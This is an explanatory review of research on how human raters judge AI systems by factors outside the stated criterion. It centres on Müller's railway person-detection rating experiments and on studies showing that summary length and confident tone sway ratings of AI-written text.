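# When human raters judge more than the task an AI was given

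## What does it mean to judge more than the assigned task?

Romy Müller (2025), in *How Humans Evaluate AI Systems for Person Detection in Automatic Train Operation*, asked lay people to rate an AI system that highlights people near railway tracks in camera images. She told them that detecting people was the system's only job and that it could not judge danger. They still rated it lower for missing a person in danger, for instance right in front of the train, than for missing someone far away and clear of the tracks.

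Müller, a psychologist at TUD Dresden University of Technology, concluded from this that "humans may sometimes evaluate more than the AI's performance on the assigned task". This is a conjecture based on three experiments, each with 33 participants, run in one laboratory with nearly the same images. The experiments used no real AI. Müller placed the highlights by hand so that she could control exactly who went undetected. In two related studies from the same group, *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (Müller, 2025) and *When more precision is worse* (Müller and Klausing, 2026), people rated a simulated AI that had to decide whether a scene was dangerous. XAI stands for explainable AI, a family of methods for showing what a model's decision depends on. Because judging danger was the AI's assigned task, raters who thought about danger were not going beyond it. Neither study therefore tests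 the conjecture again, though Müller and Klausing repeat it.

The assigned task is what the makers or users of an AI system asked it to do. The stated criterion is what the organisers of an evaluation told the raters to judge. An off-task factor is anything that affects a rating even though the stated criterion excludes it. In the train experiments, the assigned task was to detect people, the stated criterion was that the system should find everyone and not mistake objects for people, and the off-task factor was danger.

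The task an AI is assigned can differ from the criterion its raters are given. Suppose a firm builds a chatbot to answer tax questions and asks its raters only whether the answers are polite. A rater who marks down a polite but wrong answer has judged more than the firm asked, and most people would be glad of it. Whether a factor is off-task also depends on the system being rated. In the two related studies, danger is outside the criterion for a person detector but central to the criterion for the danger classifier.

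### Why people's ratings matter

Some evaluations don't need a person to judge the system's output. If someone has already drawn a box around every person in an image, a program can count the people the system missed and the objects it mistook for people. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates the annotator, who labels test data beforehand, from the evaluator, who judges what the system produced. An evaluation typically needs an evaluator, either a person or another AI system, when nobody has labelled the data and success has no mathematical definition, as with a poem or a piece of advice.

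Person detection is a useful test case because the right answer is known. Müller could tell who was in each image and who was highlighted, so ratings that changed for reasons other than accuracy stood out. A chatbot's advice seldom has a known right answer, so such changes would be much harder to see.

Even technical safety audits depend on human judgment, because people remain responsible for deciding whether a system is good enough. Researchers also use human ratings to check automatic ones. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), a language model judge scored texts that participants had produced with the help of chatbots. To check its scores, three people rated a sample of the same texts. Overall, the judge agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another. For texts made with GPT models, the judge's average score was 3.85 and the human average was 3.52. This kind of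 comparison treats the human score as correct and counts the gap as the judge's error. If all three people had let the same extra consideration affect their scores, a judge that did the same would have looked more accurate than one that kept to the criterion.

Developers also train chatbots on such ratings. In a common method, people choose between pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developers adjust the chatbot so that its answers score well with that second model. If something unrelated to the task influenced the raters, it can therefore also influence the chatbot's answers.

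### A detector and a train

Much of the dispute over the conjecture is about the difference between a component and a whole system. A person detector, for example, is one component of a system, a train that must not hit anyone. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) uses the example of a driverless regional train with many AI components and works through the safety case for just one, a track detector that sorts the points of a camera image into track and everything else. The detector does not brake, so another part of the train has to determine how the train responds to its output.

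That decision takes more than knowing that a person is there. In *Beyond object identification*, Müller and Schmidt (2024) showed 33 train drivers images with possible obstacles and asked them to rate the risk of a collision and explain their rating. The drivers reasoned about what people were doing and what they might be thinking. A passenger on a platform is near the tracks but usually no threat, and a train that made an emergency stop for every such passenger would be useless. In earlier interviews that Müller and Schmidt review, drivers worried less about track workers, who know to step aside, than about children. A car standing on a level crossing may be a smaller risk than one approaching it fast, because the standing car will have gone by the time the train arrives.

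Safety engineers call safety an emergent property, meaning that it arises from how the parts of a system interact. Nancy Leveson describes it this way in slides that USENIX, an association for computing professionals, has put online. A train can therefore be unsafe even if its detector is flawless, while an imperfect detector may do no harm if the train checks many images a second and has other sensors to fall back on.

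Müller interprets her results to mean that raters may have judged the whole system instead of the component, scoring collision avoidance when they were instructed to score detection. Replacing the assigned task with a wider one in this way is called task shift. If two detectors each miss five people out of a hundred, they are equally good by a plain count of misses. But if one misses five passengers at the far end of a platform and the other misses five people on the rails, hardly anyone would want the second one on a train.

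Engineers have the same worry about plain counts. Hunter, McDermid and Burton (2024), in *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems*, warn that average performance can hide rare kinds of situation where a system always does badly. For cars, Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, propose a score based on the possible consequences of missing an object. If the car might hit the object, they estimate the impact speed and the kind of road user, then assign a factor of 0.9 for a collision with almost no effect, 0.75 for a risk of minor injuries, 0.5 for a risk of serious injuries and 0 where death is likely. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, report evidence that such weighting may be worthwhile. Across detection models, a standard accuracy score had a correlation of 0.70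 (ignoring the sign) with the collision rate in simulated driving. The correlation was 0.93 for a score that also penalised models for placing an obstacle too far away or failing to cover all of it as seen from the car.

So giving more weight to dangerous misses can be reasonable. Volk and colleagues put their weights in a formula, where anyone can read them, and apply the same weights to every system. But when a rater privately factors in danger, the result looks like a detection score, and readers can't tell how much of it reflects detection.

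### Four things that look alike

A rating can stray from the stated criterion for several reasons, and only one of them is what Müller's conjecture is about.

Raters may disagree at random. Two judges at a diving contest give the same dive 7.5 and 8, and on another day they might have swapped scores. Averaging over more judges removes most of this randomness. Raters may also differ consistently in strictness, but a strict judge who sees every dive will still rank them fairly. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a study of people evaluating chatbot answers, found that evaluators kept diverging even after the task became simpler, partly because each had a personal threshold for what was good enough.

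Raters may lack the skill to spot mistakes. A parent who knows no French will miss wrong accents in a French dictation, however carefully they mark it, so the solution is a marker who knows French. Lack of skill explains little in the train experiments, where, according to Müller, the people, the objects and the system's mistakes were all easy to see.

The criterion may also be unclear. If three neighbours are asked to pick the best jam at a village fair, one might go by taste, another by how well it has set, and the third by how little sugar is in it, and all three will have followed the instruction. In *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, Müller deliberately left the criterion open. Raters could consider both whether the AI's decision was correct and how well its explanation fitted, and combine these as they liked. Because this excluded so little, it is hard to call anything they considered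 off-task.

The train experiments are ambiguous on this point. Raters answered the question "How well has the AI done its job?", and the instructions explained the job but not how many points to deduct for a miss. A rater could accept that the system has no concept of danger, judge only detection, and still consider missing a person on the rails the worst detection error. Müller calls what happened a shift in the task definition. That reading is plausible, but some of the effect may arise because raters had to decide for themselves how heavily to penalize an error.

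The conjecture is that something outside the assigned task shifts raters' scores in a consistent direction. For example, a teacher marking a spelling test might take a point off untidy papers, even though she can read every word and knows that only the letters count. *It Is More Than Just the Message* (Graham, Harris and Hebert, 2011) pooled nine comparisons of this kind from research on student essays. In nearly all of them, teachers or trainee teachers marked more and less legible copies of the same text, mostly for the quality of its content. The less legible copies scored 0.76 standard deviations lower on average. For school pupils the gap was about one standard deviation, enough to move a paper from the 50th percentile to somewhere between the 22nd and the 10th. The effect varied a good deal between experiments, and one of the nine found no penalty. None of the markers had been trained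 in how to score.

Adding more raters does not correct a bias they all share. If thirty teachers each take off a point for untidy writing, their average is a point too low, and their close agreement makes it look trustworthy.

### Scores, error marks and choices

Raters give their verdicts in a few standard forms, which differ in how much an off-task factor can affect the verdict. The most common form is a score on a scale. Müller's participants rated each of the ten images in a sequence by clicking on a slider from "very poorly" to "very well", which recorded a number from 0 to 100. They then gave the whole sequence a single score in the same way, which is a holistic rating. Raters using a scale have to decide how bad an error was as well as whether there was one, and other considerations can easily affect their judgment of how bad it was.

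Raters have less to judge with a yes-or-no error mark than with a performance score, because they only decide whether the system missed anyone in the image. Danger can hardly change the answer if the rater can see everybody. But a missed person on the rails then counts the same as one on a distant platform. Müller and Klausing used both methods. Their raters first pressed a button to indicate whether the AI's decision was correct, then saw the explanation and scored its performance on a slider.

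In the third form, the rater chooses between two outputs, as on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote on the answers of two chatbots. Raters don't have to decide what a score of 70 means. But their choice doesn't show the reason for it, so when two answers are about equally correct, any difference in length, tone or layout can decide the vote. According to *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, human and AI evaluators are also both prone to favour an output because of the order in which the outputs are presented.

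### Undeserved blame and undeserved credit

The opening case looks like undeserved blame, because the detector loses points over a danger it can't recognise. The same ratings can also be read as leniency. Compared with a criterion that counts every miss equally, raters are harsh when the detector misses the person on the rails and mild when it misses the person far away, and we can't tell from the ratings alone which of the two is the distortion. Other blame was more clearly undeserved. A few of Müller's participants said they had taken points off when the system highlighted people who were obviously not in danger, even though those detections were correct.

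Raters can also give an AI credit it doesn't deserve. In the experiment by Müller and Klausing, the AI explained each verdict on a trespasser by showing five other images that it supposedly treated as similar. If all five had the same scenery as the original, that was a warning sign, because the AI might be relying on the background, which has no bearing on danger. The instructions had told raters that too much similarity could mean trouble with new images. Yet repeated scenery never lowered the ratings, and it raised them when the five images varied in how close the person was to the tracks. Most of the 59 participants were indifferent to the background overall, while 14 preferred it repeated and 5 preferred it varied.

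Evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* tended to value dense chatbot answers with many references, whether or not the references were credible or relevant. They also wanted more explanation than the prompt asked for. They could therefore prefer a padded answer with doubtful sources to one that kept strictly to the question.

In seven comparisons, Graham and colleagues found that the same student essay, with its errors left in, scored about half a standard deviation lower when typed than when handwritten. Typed text is easier to read, so markers who reward legibility should score it higher. One explanation in the earlier research is that markers expect typed text to be finished and give handwritten pages the benefit of the doubt.

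In Müller's railway study, misplaced credit could hide a fault. Some of the image sequences contained objects that might be dangerous, such as a pram on the tracks, and several participants said they had marked the system down for not highlighting them. A detector that mistook the empty pram for a person would be raising a false alarm, but Müller suspects that raters might accept it or even prefer it. The mistake would then not appear in the audit.

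## Did raters judge danger when told to judge detection?

Müller's evidence comes from three simulated safety audits, which she describes in *How Humans Evaluate AI Systems for Person Detection in Automatic Train Operation*. The 99 participants came from her university's participant pool. Their average age was about 28, and they received course credit or ten euros an hour.

### How the audits worked

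Each participant saw 48 sequences of ten still images, plus two for practice. Müller had picked the images by hand from video so that something visibly changed from one to the next. For 41 of the 50 sequences, she used public footage from *RailGoerl24* (Tagiew, Wunderlich and colleagues, 2025), which shows people in a shunting yard crossing the tracks, lying on them or standing around in groups. The other nine show passengers waiting or walking at ordinary stations. Every image contained one to fifteen people, and a transparent red ellipse over a person meant the AI had detected them.

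Participants watched an instruction video of less than three minutes. They then scored the images in each sequence one by one, with the original on the left and the highlighted version on the right. After the tenth image, they watched a replay, scored the whole sequence and typed an explanation of that score. The session took between 45 minutes and two and a half hours. Müller based nearly all her analyses on the whole-sequence scores.

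In every experiment, the AI made no mistakes in a third of the sequences. In another third, it made what Müller calls plausible misses, failing to detect someone who was hard to see because they were small, faint, partly hidden or in an unusual posture. Only the last third differed between experiments. In Experiment 1, the AI made implausible misses, overlooking someone in plain sight. In Experiment 2, it made false alarms, finding everyone but also highlighting an object, such as a safety vest or a poster with people on it. In Experiment 3, it made a plausible miss and a false alarm in the same sequence.

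To keep the scenes themselves from distorting these comparisons, Müller grouped the sequences in threes with a common theme, such as three different people lying on the tracks, and rotated the mistakes among them from one participant to the next. A sequence that one person saw with perfect highlights was one that another saw with a miss. She could not rotate danger in the same way, because it is part of the scene and stays the same in every version. Her evidence on danger is therefore weaker than her evidence on the types of mistake.

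### Perfect detection, misses and false alarms

The raters did judge detection. Sequences without mistakes averaged 95.0 in Experiment 1, plausible misses 66.2 and implausible misses 53.9. In Experiment 2 the averages were 95.1 for perfect detection, 65.3 for misses and 78.8 for false alarms. In Experiment 3 they were 95.8 for perfect detection, 71.5 for misses and 65.1 for a miss combined with a false alarm. (The journal's table for Experiment 2 repeats most of the numbers from Experiment 1 by mistake. The correct table is in the preprint of *How Humans Evaluate AI Systems for Person Detection in Automatic Train Operation*.)

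A false alarm alone lowered a sequence's score by about 16 points, but adding one to a miss lowered it by only another 6, so the raters did not simply add up penalties. They may also have scored sequences against one another. The plausible misses were identical in all three experiments, yet they scored five or six points higher in Experiment 3, where the other faulty sequences contained two kinds of mistake. Müller sees no evidence that the surrounding mistakes mattered, and since different people took part in each experiment, the rise could be chance.

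### On the tracks, or just close?

To measure danger, Müller recorded whether the missed people were inside the train's profile (the space in which a passing train would hit them) and how far they were from the train. Distances under 40 metres counted as close, 40 to 80 metres as medium, and over 80 metres as far.

In Experiment 1, plausible misses scored 36.3 when the person was on the tracks and close, and 81.9 when the person was off the tracks and far away. The scores were 38.3 and 80.1 in Experiment 2, and 44.8 and 84.9 in Experiment 3. Müller found no other factor with such a large effect on the ratings.

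In these pairs, however, people near the train are both in more danger and larger in the picture. Overlooking a large figure is a worse detection failure than overlooking a small one, even if nobody is at risk, so a fairer test compares misses on and off the tracks at the same distance. The gaps below are calculated from Müller's averages for plausible misses.

| Experiment | Distance from the train | On the tracks | Off the tracks | Gap |
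|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Close | 36.3 | 68.6 | 32.3 |
| 1 | Medium | 56.9 | 76.5 | 19.6 |
| 1 | Far | 62.3 | 81.9 | 19.6 |
| 2 | Close | 38.3 | 68.5 | 30.2 |
| 2 | Medium | 53.4 | 77.8 | 24.4 |
| 2 | Far | 56.6 | 80.1 | 23.5 |
| 3 | Close | 44.8 | 75.0 | 30.2 |
| 3 | Medium | 60.4 | 82.0 | 21.6 |
| 3 | Far | 67.7 | 84.9 | 17.2 |

At every distance, raters gave a lower score when the missed person was on the tracks, a difference that apparent size can't explain. Averaged over the three distances, this gap was 23 to 26 points in each experiment, a little over half of the difference between the extreme positions.

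Distance also mattered more on the tracks than off them. In Experiment 1, ratings fell by 26 points between far and close misses on the tracks, but by 13 points off the tracks. The drops were 18 and 12 points in Experiment 2, and 23 and 10 in Experiment 3. If distance mattered only because nearby people are easier to see, the two drops should be about the same. A rater thinking about the train would lower their ratings more for close misses on the tracks, since being close to a train is much worse for someone standing in its way.

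The implausible misses in Experiment 1 are another check, because all of those people were easy to see. Few of them were far away, so Müller combined the medium and far distances. On the tracks, the scores were 44.9 for close misses and 45.7 for more distant ones. Off the tracks, they were 63.7 and 66.9. Distance no longer made a significant difference, but scores were still about 20 points lower on the tracks. This suggests that much of the distance effect for plausible misses came from visibility, and that the effect of the tracks had another cause. Danger is the obvious candidate, although we might expect raters concerned with danger to care about distance too. Perhaps they assumed that a train could not stop in time for anyone they could see clearly.

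Comparing people at equal distances still leaves some doubt about whether raters were judging danger. The tracks ahead usually run through the middle of a forward-facing camera's picture, so a missed person there may be more conspicuous. People on and off the tracks may also have been missed for different reasons. People close to the train rarely looked tiny, so they were hard to see mainly because something hid them or because they were crouching or lying down. Raters seldom excused a miss because of an unusual posture. If people on the tracks were more often lying down, that could explain part of the especially large gap at close range.

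There were also few scenes to compare. Each rater saw 16 sequences with plausible misses, spread over six positions, or fewer than three per position on average. In Experiment 1, close misses on the tracks scored lower when the person was hard to see (36.3) than when in plain sight (44.9). Difficulty alone should have produced the opposite pattern, so this result looks like an effect of the small number of scenes.

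### What false alarms add

If raters only counted errors, a false alarm would lower their ratings as much as a miss. In Experiment 2, false alarms lowered ratings by 13.5 points less than misses overall. But Müller noticed that almost none of the objects that the AI mistook for people were on the tracks (this happened in only two of the 48 sequences), so she repeated the comparison using only positions off the tracks. Misses then scored 68.5 close to the train, 77.8 at medium distance and 80.1 far away, while false alarms scored 77.8, 78.6 and 81.8. Only the difference at close range was significant. Most of the extra penalty for misses therefore came from cases where a person was on the tracks.

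This fits the idea that raters were thinking about collisions, since a false alarm might make a train brake unnecessarily but wouldn't kill anyone. Earlier research on automation often found that false alarms harmed people's trust and performance more than misses did. Those studies mostly used tasks in which people struggled to spot the targets themselves, so they are not a close comparison.

The same numbers are evidence against a complete task shift. When the detector missed a distant person who was clear of the tracks, raters scored it lower than perfect detection by 13 points in Experiment 1, 15 in Experiment 2 and 11 in Experiment 3, though someone judging only collision avoidance should hardly mind that mistake. A false alarm far from the train lowered the score by 13 points. The raters seem to have mixed the assigned task with a wider one, so that they deducted some points for any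 error and a good deal more for a dangerous one.

### Factors that belong to the task

Müller also tested whether ratings depended on how long the AI missed someone, how many people were in the scene and how hard the missed person was to see. How long the AI missed someone is clearly part of detection, because overlooking a person in ten images is a bigger failure than overlooking them in two, but it affected ratings surprisingly little. In Experiment 1, plausible misses scored 73.4 when they affected two images and 61.3 when they affected all ten. Five times as many errors lowered the rating by 12 points, while the person being on the tracks lowered it by at least 19 at the same distance.

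Beyond two images, the number of affected images made no significant difference to ratings. With plausible and implausible misses combined, ratings averaged 55.5 for three affected images, 56.1 for four to nine and 57.8 for ten. Someone checking a detector's accuracy would want to know whether it lost a person for three images or never found them. Raters may have cared more about the pattern of errors than their number. In about 13% of explanations in Experiment 1, they commented that the AI had lost someone or detected them only on and off. Müller suspects that losing a person the AI had already found looked strange in itself.

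The number of people in the scene is also relevant to judging detection. An AI that misses the only person there has detected nobody, while missing one person in a group of six still leaves five correct detections. In Experiment 1, scores for plausible misses rose with group size at first, from 57.4 with one person in the scene to 72.6 with two to four and 75.9 with five to seven. With eight or more people, the score fell back to 58.7. Müller points out that the large groups in her images were often doing something dangerous, such as crossing the tracks. If that explains the drop, raters gave danger more weight than group size, even though group size was relevant to their assigned task. The drop also appeared in the other two experiments, but those used the same groups in the same places.

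Difficulty is harder to classify. The instructions said that the AI should detect everyone, so strictly, every miss counts the same. But someone judging how good a detector is could reasonably forgive it for missing a person who appears only as a dark speck under a tree. Raters made some allowance for difficulty. Plausible misses scored 56.4 when the person was fairly easy to see, 73.2 when it was moderately difficult and 69.9 when it was very difficult. Still, missing even barely visible people lowered the AI's score by about 25 points compared with a perfect performance.

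Müller warns that this leniency may have reflected judgments about danger. Tiny figures tend to be far away, which leaves the train more time to brake. Difficulty, distance and danger so often went together in her images that their effects can't be cleanly separated. Comparing figures on and off the tracks is the best available test, but it removes only some of the overlap.

### Evidence that fits less well

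Raters punished the AI for missing people in danger but did not reward it for detecting them. If they had been scoring collision avoidance, they should have done both. Perfect sequences scored about 95 whether or not anyone was at risk, and fifteen correct detections scored no higher than a single one.

The rating scale may explain why detecting endangered people earned no bonus. Many raters began with full marks and deducted points for mistakes, so a flawless sequence had almost no room to score higher. Written comments from Experiment 1 support this. Some raters praised the AI for highlighting people they could not yet make out, but the scores didn't reflect that praise. Müller suggests a scale with zero in the middle, or separate scales for good and bad points. Without a change like that, we can infer little from the missing bonus about whether raters valued detecting endangered people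 more highly.

The written explanations are a bigger problem for the conjecture. Müller sorted their content into 44 categories. Danger came up in 7.3% of explanations in Experiment 1, 8.8% in Experiment 2 and 8.4% in Experiment 3. Some explanations were for sequences without mistakes, where raters had less reason to mention danger. But even if they mentioned it only when the AI had made a mistake, it would have come up in 11 to 13% of the explanations for those sequences. A related category, how relevant it was to detect someone, appeared in about 6% of explanations. The standard deviation for danger was larger than the average in every experiment, which suggests that a few people wrote about it often and many hardly ever did.

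Most explanations were about detection. In Experiment 1, 62.5% mentioned a correct detection and 62.7% mentioned a miss. Raters rarely discussed what the AI could or should be able to do, and Müller takes this as a sign that they mostly evaluated its actual task.

Raters did mention position fairly often. In Experiment 1, 13.7% of explanations said that someone was on the tracks and 15.2% mentioned distance from the train. Müller sees this as confirmation of the effect in the ratings. It could be, but a rater who writes that the AI missed the man on the tracks may just be making clear which man. Müller and Schmidt raise the same problem with their interviews of train drivers, who may have mentioned where someone was standing to identify the person. How often people mention something is a poor guide to how much it affects their judgment. Danger can also influence people who don't write the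 word, so the explanations don't refute the conjecture either.

### How train drivers judge danger

The drivers in that interview study gave fuller judgments of danger. For each of 15 images, they also explained what would make the situation better or worse. They made 11,741 statements, an average of nearly 24 per driver for each image. Of these, 9.6% concerned who the people in the image were, 7.1% what they might be thinking or perceiving, 6.9% where they were, 5.9% how they were moving, and 5.2% what they were doing. Drivers also talked a good deal about their own train, especially its speed.

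Müller's lay raters wrote mainly about position. In Experiment 1, 3.9% of their explanations mentioned movement and 0.9% mentioned what someone might do next. They never speculated about people's thoughts or intentions. The difference from the drivers is large, although the percentages are not directly comparable because the drivers gave long interviews about danger while the raters wrote short notes about an AI.

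Position is also only a rough measure of danger. On a scale from 1 to 10, the drivers gave an average of 7.9 to a person walking between the rails and 1.9 to passengers behind the safety line on a platform, which fits a simple rule that people on the tracks are in danger and people off them are not. But they gave 7.6 to a parent and child walking beside the tracks, and only 4.4 to a track worker between two tracks. Müller and Schmidt used these ratings only for rough comparison, but the ratings are enough to show that a rater who looked only at who was on the tracks would often disagree with a driver about who was in danger.

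The drivers seldom mentioned how close people were to the train. They were much more interested in where people were relative to the tracks. Lay raters mentioned distance from the train about as often as anything else in the picture, and some may have been thinking of how visible a person was.

Müller gives two possible reasons for the contrast. Lay people may lack the drivers' expertise, or they may have ignored the other cues because they didn't expect the AI to understand them. The experiment by Müller and Klausing, in which the AI's task was to judge danger, favours her second reason. Ratings were 11.6 points higher when the images that the AI gave as its explanation matched the original in the person's distance from the tracks, 8.2 points higher when they matched in the direction the person was facing, and 6.2 points higher when they matched in the person's action. So lay people can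 respond to more than position when danger is the assigned task. But they may partly have been rewarding any kind of match between the images, and ratings of images are a different kind of evidence from written comments.

If raters in the person-detection study did leave out cues they thought the AI could not use, they were partly following their instructions. They would have accepted that the AI could not interpret behaviour, but still penalised it for missing people in the train's path.

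### Whole sequences scored lower than their images

Müller did not predict whether scoring a whole sequence would give a different result from averaging the scores of its ten images. It made no difference for perfect sequences, but the whole-sequence score was lower for every kind of mistake. In Experiment 1, sequences with plausible misses scored 66.2 as a whole, while their images averaged 74.5. For implausible misses, the scores were 53.9 and 69.0. The differences in the other two experiments were between 5 and 11 points.

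Suppose the AI misses someone in two of the ten images, and a rater gives 95 to each of the eight good images and zero to the two bad ones. The average would be 76. In Experiment 1, raters gave whole sequences of this kind lower scores than that: 73.4 if the misses were plausible and 64.3 if they were implausible. Even with zeros for the two bad images, averages that low would require marking down the good ones too.

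It is unclear what this means for the conjecture. A rater who remembered that a train checks many images in a row might forgive a brief lapse, while one who pictured an accident might think a single lapse at the wrong moment is enough to cause it. Task order could also have contributed, because participants always scored the sequence after going through all of its images and watching the replay. Müller analysed the effect of position only in the whole-sequence scores, so it is also unclear whether danger mattered as much when people judged one image at a time. She has published the ratings, so other researchers could check this.

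### How far the results reach

Müller calls her findings highly replicable, and the pattern appeared in three separate groups of people. But all three groups saw the same sequences with the same plausible misses, so if something peculiar about the scenes on the tracks had lowered the ratings, it would have done so every time. The repetition makes it likely that similar people would rate these images the same way, but it is much weaker evidence about other images. Müller acknowledges that 48 sequences are few and that several factors overlapped in them. Better material was hard to find because, as Tagiew and colleagues note, there is far less public image data for railways than for roads.

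The fake AI is a smaller concern. A real detector makes stranger errors than the ones Müller invented, and it usually gives a confidence score. Her raters saw only whether the AI had highlighted someone. They might have judged it differently if they had seen a confidence score of 45% for the person on the rails.

The wording is a more serious problem. The raters were asked about the AI's "job" and may have taken the word broadly. The video defined the job narrowly, but it also introduced the study as research on how people evaluate the safety of AI systems, so participants could reasonably think the question included safety. The drivers' interviews show how easily people reinterpret a loose question. When Müller and Schmidt asked how ambiguous a situation was, some drivers rated whether they knew what was happening and others whether they knew how to react. Many switched between the two from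 one image to the next, and the researchers could not interpret the numbers.

The description of the task itself puts some emphasis on danger. Tagiew and colleagues write that driverless trains must detect obstacles, especially people, in the danger zone of the train's path. Müller's raters were told to consider everyone, wherever they stood. But the engineers who produced most of the footage were thinking particularly of people on the tracks, so it would not be surprising if lay raters were too.

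As of late 2026, there seems to be no independent replication and no study in which experts rate the same sequences. Germany's Federal Railway Authority is funding XRAISE, the project behind the research, from 2024 to 2026. According to TU Dresden's *New project* (2023), XRAISE aims to use explainable AI to improve safety evaluations of AI. Specialists would carry out such evaluations, and Müller expects them to differ from her participants and from one another. AI experts might pay more attention to what the detector can do, while railway experts might care about danger even more than lay people did. She doubts that training would remove the effect, since psychologists have often found that people remain biased after instruction.

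## Does the same thing happen when people rate AI-written text?

A rater can see at a glance that a detector has missed someone, but they have to read the source article to judge a summary, and they may have to look up facts to judge a chatbot's answer. That effort gives raters of text more reason to rely on something other than the stated criterion. The two most detailed experiments on this question are from 2022 and 2023 and used systems that developers have long since replaced. Nobody appears to have repeated either experiment with current models, though several studies from 2025 and 2026 are relevant to the same question.

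### Rating a summary without the article

Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, asked online workers to rate summaries that 12 AI systems had produced for 100 news articles. In one version of the task, workers saw the article and scored from 1 to 5 how well each summary captured its key points. The instructions told them to consider whether the summary contained all the important aspects and only those. In another version, workers didn't see the article. They had to imagine that the text summarised a longer news story and say how good they thought it was.

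Across the 12 systems, the average scores from workers who had the article and workers who did not had a correlation of 0.926, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The scores should have differed more often, because nobody can tell what a summary has left out without seeing the article. A smooth summary that skips the main event should score well without the article and badly with it. Both sets of scores also rose with the length of the summaries, with a correlation of 0.875 for workers who had the article and 0.833 for those who did not. It seems that people who were supposed to judge coverage were largely judging whether the text looked like a good summary, and longer summaries looked better.

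Liu and colleagues also measured coverage more mechanically, by splitting each article's reference summary into single facts and having workers check which ones appeared in each AI summary. These fact scores had almost no correlation with the ratings (−0.093 when raters had the article and 0.048 when they didn't).

The comparison is not quite fair to the raters. The fact score included a penalty for summaries longer than the reference, and the researchers had set the penalty so that the score would no longer rise with length. Ratings that do rise with length could hardly agree with it. Without the penalty, the share of facts found correlates with length at about 0.76, calculated from the averages that Liu and colleagues give for the 12 systems. Longer summaries tended to contain more of the facts, so workers who preferred them were partly rewarding coverage.

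The reference summaries may also have been poor. Workers who could see the article rated the summaries' coverage at 2.94 on average, lower than the coverage rating of any of the four AI systems in the same comparison. If the references left out important points, a careful rater would disagree with any score based on them.

Length cannot be the whole explanation, though. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, wrote summaries that averaged 69.5 words, the same as those from an older model called BART. Workers gave GPT-3 the higher score for coverage, 3.76 against 3.52, even though its summaries contained only 27% of the reference facts, compared with 37% for BART. They also preferred GPT-3's summaries when they had no article, by 3.72 to 3.58, so something about the writing itself appealed to them.

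Liu and colleagues then looked at four workers who had each rated about 20 examples in both versions of the task. A worker's own two scores had a correlation of 0.404, while their coverage score and the other workers' average coverage score had a correlation of only 0.188. A worker's taste in summaries therefore predicted their coverage score better than the scores of other people who had read the same article. This is the study's most direct evidence that raters scored something besides coverage, but it comes from very few people, and some may have remembered a summary from one version and scored it similarly in the other.

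The correlations also come from only twelve systems. By the standard formula, a correlation of −0.09 in a sample that small is compatible with a true value anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.5, so the fact scores could still be moderately related to the ratings. The correlation of 0.926 is more precise, with a range of roughly 0.75 to 0.98, but it compares averages over 100 articles, which cancel out differences between single summaries. For individual summaries, the correlation between the two kinds of rating was 0.526.

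Some of that agreement has an innocent explanation. Workers saw all the systems' summaries together, so those without the article could guess what mattered from the facts that kept recurring. The researchers also didn't vary length while keeping the content the same, so we can't tell from their figures whether length itself raised any scores.

### When an irrelevant answer looks untrue

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, gave their raters a much more explicit criterion. Online workers read responses to requests for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and marked whether each contained any of ten kinds of error, such as factual mistakes, repetition or refusing a reasonable request. The researchers instructed them to judge each kind separately, giving the example of a correct but irrelevant response, which should lose marks for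 relevance but not for factuality.

As an attention check, the researchers included "distractors", responses that a model had written to a different request. For example, a question about how to make sloe gin might be paired with an accurate guide to mending a bicycle tyre. Each distractor appeared beside the same model's response to the right request, and the two should contain the same number of factual errors on average.

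Workers correctly marked the distractors as irrelevant and didn't find them more repetitive or worse formatted. But they marked the distractors more often as factually wrong and self-contradictory. The researchers suspect that workers formed a low opinion of the whole response and let it influence their other marks. Psychologists call this a halo effect. Here it seems to have affected only the qualities that take effort to check.

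Some of these workers may have had a better reason for their marks. A description of a kettle that appears under the specifications of a lamp is false as a description of the lamp. The instructions ruled out this reading by asking for factual accuracy regardless of the request, but the mistake is easy to make and would produce the same marks without any halo effect.

### Confident wording

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues varied the tone of the responses by telling the models to answer in either a cautious, uncertain way or an authoritative, persuasive one. Workers saw the responses but not these instructions. The researchers also checked 300 of the 1,500 responses themselves to estimate the actual number of errors. The table gives the percentage of responses that each group marked as containing an error, excluding refusals.

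| Tone | Factual errors, according to workers | Factual errors, according to researchers | Request misrepresented, according to workers | Request misrepresented, according to researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 | 8.5 | 14.6 |
| Normal | 4.3 | 20.3 | 5.0 | 15.2 |
| Confident | 2.2 | 24.6 | 2.6 | 19.3 |

Workers found fewer errors as the tone became more confident, while the researchers found more. Anyone who relied on the workers' marks would have picked the confident style as the most accurate, although by the researchers' count it was the least. (The cautious responses tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.)

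The researchers' figures are rough. They checked about 60 responses in each of five styles, so the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% is only seven or eight responses. They also knew what they were testing, and they don't describe their marks as strictly unbiased. The workers' marks are stronger evidence, because they fell by about two thirds between the cautious and the confident responses. Unless the confident responses were that much more accurate, and the researchers' checks gave no sign of that, the tone affected the workers' marks.

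Not every impressive style had this effect. Other hidden instructions asked for either simple or technical language, and workers marked factual errors in 5.1% of the simple responses and 4.4% of the technical ones, which was not a significant difference.

Whatever the tone, the workers also marked fewer of both kinds of error than the researchers did. They were supposed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they earned 60 pence for each pair of responses, and many probably checked very little. This kind of lack of effort or knowledge played little part in the train experiments. But carelessness alone would make workers miss errors in every style, so it doesn't explain why they missed so many more in confident responses.

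### What an overall score rewards

Hosking and colleagues had another group of workers give each response in the first experiment an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered that score using lasso regression, which gives each factor a weight and reduces the weakest weights to zero. Six of the ten kinds of error kept some weight. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, while factual errors and misrepresenting the request had much smaller weights.

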